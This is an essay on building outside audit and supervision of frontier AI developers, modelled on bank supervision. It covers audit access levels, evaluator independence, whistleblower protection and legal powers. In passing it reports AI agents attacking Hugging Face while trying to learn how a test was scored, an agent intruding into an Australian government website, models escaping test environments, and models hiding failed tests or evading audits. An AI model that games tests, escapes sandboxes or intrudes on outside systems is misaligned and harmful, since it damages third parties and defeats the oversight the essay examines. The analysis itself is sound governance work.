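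Progress since then is hard to see from outside. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that assurance at leading developers mostly covered particular model abilities and information security. They found little evidence that it covered company-wide governance or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk processes are adequate and reporting the results to the board, but that person doesn't have to be an internal auditor.

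Google and Microsoft therefore probably each have a unit that outsiders could work with if that unit learned enough about AI. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic has a comparable unit that is independent of management and covers the dangers of its models. Anthropic's risk assessment teams look more like a second line.

OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, as saying that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had held up other releases. This is more power than an internal auditor has. But directors rely heavily on what executives tell them. An evaluator with an unfinished finding also needs someone inside the company who can get the records the same day.

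A developer could fill the gap without hiring a large team. Gomez and colleagues describe one option, an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists for individual reviews. The head would stay independent of management and decide which specialists may see the most sensitive material.

### Three views of what outsiders could do

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for outside checks. It calls for private auditors with deep access to secret material and a public body to oversee them, though it doesn't call auditors a fourth line. Developers are under commercial pressure to approve their own models, and, as Anthropic also argues, an outsider can judge evidence that is too sensitive to publish.

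Brundage and colleagues would not rely mainly on governments for audits, because they doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and because they prefer to spread the power to oversee AI among several institutions. Some of the paper's more than 40 authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work from the proposal. Not every author endorses all of it.

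Sceptics reply that evaluators can inform the public but cannot control a developer unless the law supports them, an objection SE Gyges made to METR's role at Anthropic. In the CNBC story that Formosa Deportiva reposted, Andrew Freedman, the head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, says evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue have an incentive to start "rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom wants the government to license independent verifiers and helped draft the FRONTIER Act, a bill that provides for such licensing. Two members of Congress introduced it in July 2026.

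Others worry that compulsory checks would come too early. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that premature regulation, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. He is writing about regulation in general rather than audits, and he also recognises that waiting could mean tolerating high levels of risk. He suggests that companies try out imperfect safety practices and keep revising them. President Trump has gone further, praising AI executives for "self-policing". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, leaves the choice to developers, saying they "may engage" outside assessors when and as deeply as seems most useful.

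The worry about timing applies most to a law that makes every model pass a particular test. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit mandate could burden innovators without making anyone much safer. But a law can specify no test and still require developers to admit inspectors and tell them about serious incidents. Bank supervisors, for example, examined banks' records long before anyone had a good model of mortgage losses.

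### Access

A bank supervisor can ask for any record. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance to describe how far outsiders at an AI company fall short of that access. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
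| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the internal workings of key models, safety records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; secret training runs |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

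They recommend the first level for all developers near the frontier and, soon, the second for the most advanced ones. The top two levels are not yet practical. METR's place inside Anthropic seems to go beyond the second level in some ways, but METR cannot see the architecture of the models, so it falls short of the third. OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks and need approval for much of what they see.

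An evaluator with narrow access can reach a finding that is true but misleading. A developer usually has many versions of a model, including internal ones with more permissions than the public product. The evaluator could correctly report that the public version is well controlled without knowing that a riskier version runs elsewhere in the company. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". Similarly, a bank examiner could check one careful trading desk without learning that a riskier one exists.

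Investigations of the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 show how much outsiders can establish when a developer gives them access. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records of the attack. METR used only two employees and a contractor. It reported on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, that around 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that the main aim seemed to be working out how a test was scored. Without outside access, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's description of its own failure.

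But METR arrived after the damage, and at OpenAI's invitation. If OpenAI had refused to share its records, METR could have complained but could not have forced it to. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds evidence without good reason, as financial auditors can. This works only if investors, customers or regulators care about the auditor's conclusion.

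### Independence and payment

METR takes no fee for its assessments, so it depends on donors. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Donors can change their minds, so a supervisor funded by a levy on the industry would have a steadier income.

Evaluators that charge fees have a different problem, which is that they have few possible clients. Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only six AI developers, each paying the same, would get about 17% of its fees from each, so it would have to find other work or exceed the usual limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI auditors may have to be higher.

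Evaluators can also have a personal stake in the result. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that many potential assessors used to work for AI companies and may still own shares they cannot quickly sell. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, but let other team members own shares if they disclosed them. A complete ban could exclude too many of the people who understand the technology.

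Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the developer. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports such alternatives, and suggests that someone other than the developer should also choose the evaluator. Under their agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic still choose their own evaluators.

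### A protected duty to report

Arndorfer and Minto thought a fourth line would fail unless internal auditors had a safe harbour when they spoke to the supervisor. A dispute at OpenAI suggests that this protection matters at least as much in AI.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. Balesni said OpenAI had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

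OpenAI says the three fired employees broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company denies punishing them for raising concerns and says it remains committed to outside evaluators. The public evidence does not show who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. A written list of what employees may show an evaluator would have protected honest disclosures and made it easier for OpenAI to prove that a disclosure was improper.

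Evaluators need protection too. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour against lawsuits and against losing access to a company's models. It would cover only evaluators who test in good faith, follow agreed rules and protect secrets. The safe harbour would allow evaluators to speak up but would not require them to.

A breach in Australia shows why an obligation to report incidents might be necessary. According to ITPro, OpenAI's disclosures after the summer included an agent's intrusion into an Australian government website. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. Under a 72-hour rule like the one New York is about to introduce, OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion by 3 September at the latest, provided it counted as a serious incident.

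New York's rule requires a report to New York, but the people who most needed to know about the intrusion were in Canberra. A fourth line for AI would need a rule that requires warning the victims as well as the supervisor. An embedded evaluator that found the intrusion first should have the same duty, because otherwise it would have to choose between keeping its agreement with the developer and protecting someone else's computers.

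### Competence

AI evaluators are still working out what their tests mean, whereas bank examiners have established methods for valuing a bond, even if they sometimes apply them badly. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is hard to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

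Because evaluators can't test every setting, a clean report is weaker evidence than a bad one. If an evaluator sees a model hide a failed test, that shows the model can do it, but a model that never does so during the evaluation may still do it in a setting nobody tried. A fourth line could therefore give useful warnings before it could give much reassurance, and a developer should not be able to advertise "no problems found" as proof of safety.

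There are also few people to do the work. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to the CNBC story, while the largest developers employ thousands. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023), from a Japanese study group, had already listed the lack of trained auditors as an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers as auditors, which might help fairly quickly because many already have the technical skills.

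Incompetent outside testing can do direct harm. In 2026, models broke out of tests run by the contractor Irregular and reached systems outside them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries. It explained that some cyber evaluations deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do.

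Testing an AI model can itself harm outsiders. A bank examiner who carelessly checks a bond price may miss an $8 million error, but the check doesn't cause another bank to lose $8 million. An AI supervisor would therefore have to inspect the evaluators' test environments as well as the developers' models. It might also let only a few well-secured organisations run the most dangerous tests, which seems reasonable even though it would further reduce the number of evaluators.

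### Power to act

Outsiders without legal powers can still improve a model before its release. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested models and found problems that developers then fixed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both bodies as voluntary. The arrangement works as long as the developer wants to fix the problems these bodies find.

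A developer will probably fix a fault that takes two days to repair, whoever finds it. But if the repair means postponing a launch by four months while a rival releases a similar model, an evaluator's advice may not be enough to persuade the developer. The European Commission could restrict the model in the EU, but no American body has a general power to order AI developers to correct faults, as bank supervisors can order banks to do.

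Courts can act, but usually after an incident. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. The court has not yet tested that claim. A lawsuit may make developers more careful in future, but it is a slow way to stop a model that is already dangerous.

Customers and insurers could put some of the missing pressure on developers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before buying AI for uses such as health and defence. They admit that this would not reach the developers that do not sell to governments.

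Legal power would not guarantee that an evaluator acts, as the Federal Reserve's record at Silicon Valley Bank shows. But the sceptics are right that an evaluator without legal power is closer to a well-informed critic than to a supervisor. The voluntary agreements could supply part of a fourth line, mainly information gathering.

### Where banking is a poor guide

A bank's external auditor checks the accounts against accounting standards, but Brundage and colleagues say that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. Existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy, but they set few rules about what it must contain. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its policy, but if the policy is weak, the developer can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

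AI models also change much faster than a bank's accounts. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come roughly every 110 days, so about three would come out between annual audits. Findings about who may approve a release stay current for longer than findings about a model's behaviour, because companies change their approval arrangements less often than their models. An annual audit like the one in Illinois is therefore better suited to checking a company's governance than its models.

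Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each conclusion, such as the model's version and safety settings. If the developer changed one of these, the conclusion would lapse until someone rechecked it. This is sensible, but it requires the developer to tell the auditor about every important change, or the auditor to monitor the models continuously.

AI systems can also cause harm before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, so a check at launch would have come too late. External auditors and supervisors therefore need access during training and internal use, when developers are most anxious to protect their secrets.

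### A dangerous finding a month before launch

In this invented example, an American developer plans to release a model worldwide on 31 March 2027. On 1 March, its own evaluation team finds that the model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The chief executive believes the model's safeguards will stop customers from using this ability and wants to keep the release date.

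Under present rules, what happens next depends mostly on the company. The example assumes a fourth line that follows the 2015 design, a developer with an internal audit unit, and a supervisor created by Congress with powers like those of a bank supervisor.

| Who | When they learn at present | When they learn with a fourth line | Whether they can stop the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team | 1 March | 1 March | No, but it can object |
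| Chief executive | Within days | Within days | Yes |
| Board's safety committee | When executives tell it, perhaps at the final review | 3 March, from internal audit | Yes, if the company has given it that power |
| Internal audit | Perhaps never; the unit may not exist | 2 March | No, but it can go to the board |
| Embedded evaluator | When it comes across the result, if its task covers hacking | 4 March | No |
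| European Commission | When the developer tells it or it asks | 4 March, if the supervisor may share the finding | Only in the EU |
| US supervisor | No such body exists | 4 March | Yes, under the assumed law |

At present, an evaluator with METR's access at Anthropic might well find the result on its own. At a company with OpenAI's current agreements, outsiders could easily miss it, because none of the four assessors has the task of measuring hacking ability. New York's 72-hour rule will be in force by then, but a test result may not count as an incident. The Illinois audits will not begin until 2028.

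If the embedded evaluator learns of the result and disagrees with the chief executive, it has no supervisor to tell in private. It can try to publish its view, subject to the developer's redactions, but it may reasonably hesitate because a public statement that the model can break into networks might encourage someone to steal the model.

With a fourth line, internal audit passes the finding on before it has finished checking it, and a safe harbour protects the people who share it. The evaluator spends ten days trying to bypass the safeguards and succeeds in 1 attempt out of 20. Meanwhile, another developer has told the supervisor that the same safeguard failed there in January, so the supervisor can warn this developer without naming the other.

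On 16 March the evaluator reports to the board and the supervisor. A safeguard that fails once in 20 attempts gives little protection because an attacker can keep trying. In 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 64%. The supervisor has until 20 March to order a delay or record why it has not. If it orders one, the company has 11 days' notice before the planned launch, and the chief executive can challenge the order but cannot ignore it.

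Most of the gain in the first two weeks comes from reporting rules, which a developer could adopt immediately by agreement with its evaluator. Only a legislature can grant the power to order the delay. Arndorfer and Minto did not need to argue for that power because bank supervisors already had it.

A delayed launch would also leave the model running inside the company, perhaps with fewer safeguards than the released version would have had. If the supervisor's order covered only the release, engineers could spend April using the model to write software on computers connected to the internet. The order would also have to cover internal use, and the duty to report would have to start when the company first uses the model for its own work, which may be months before it sets a launch date.
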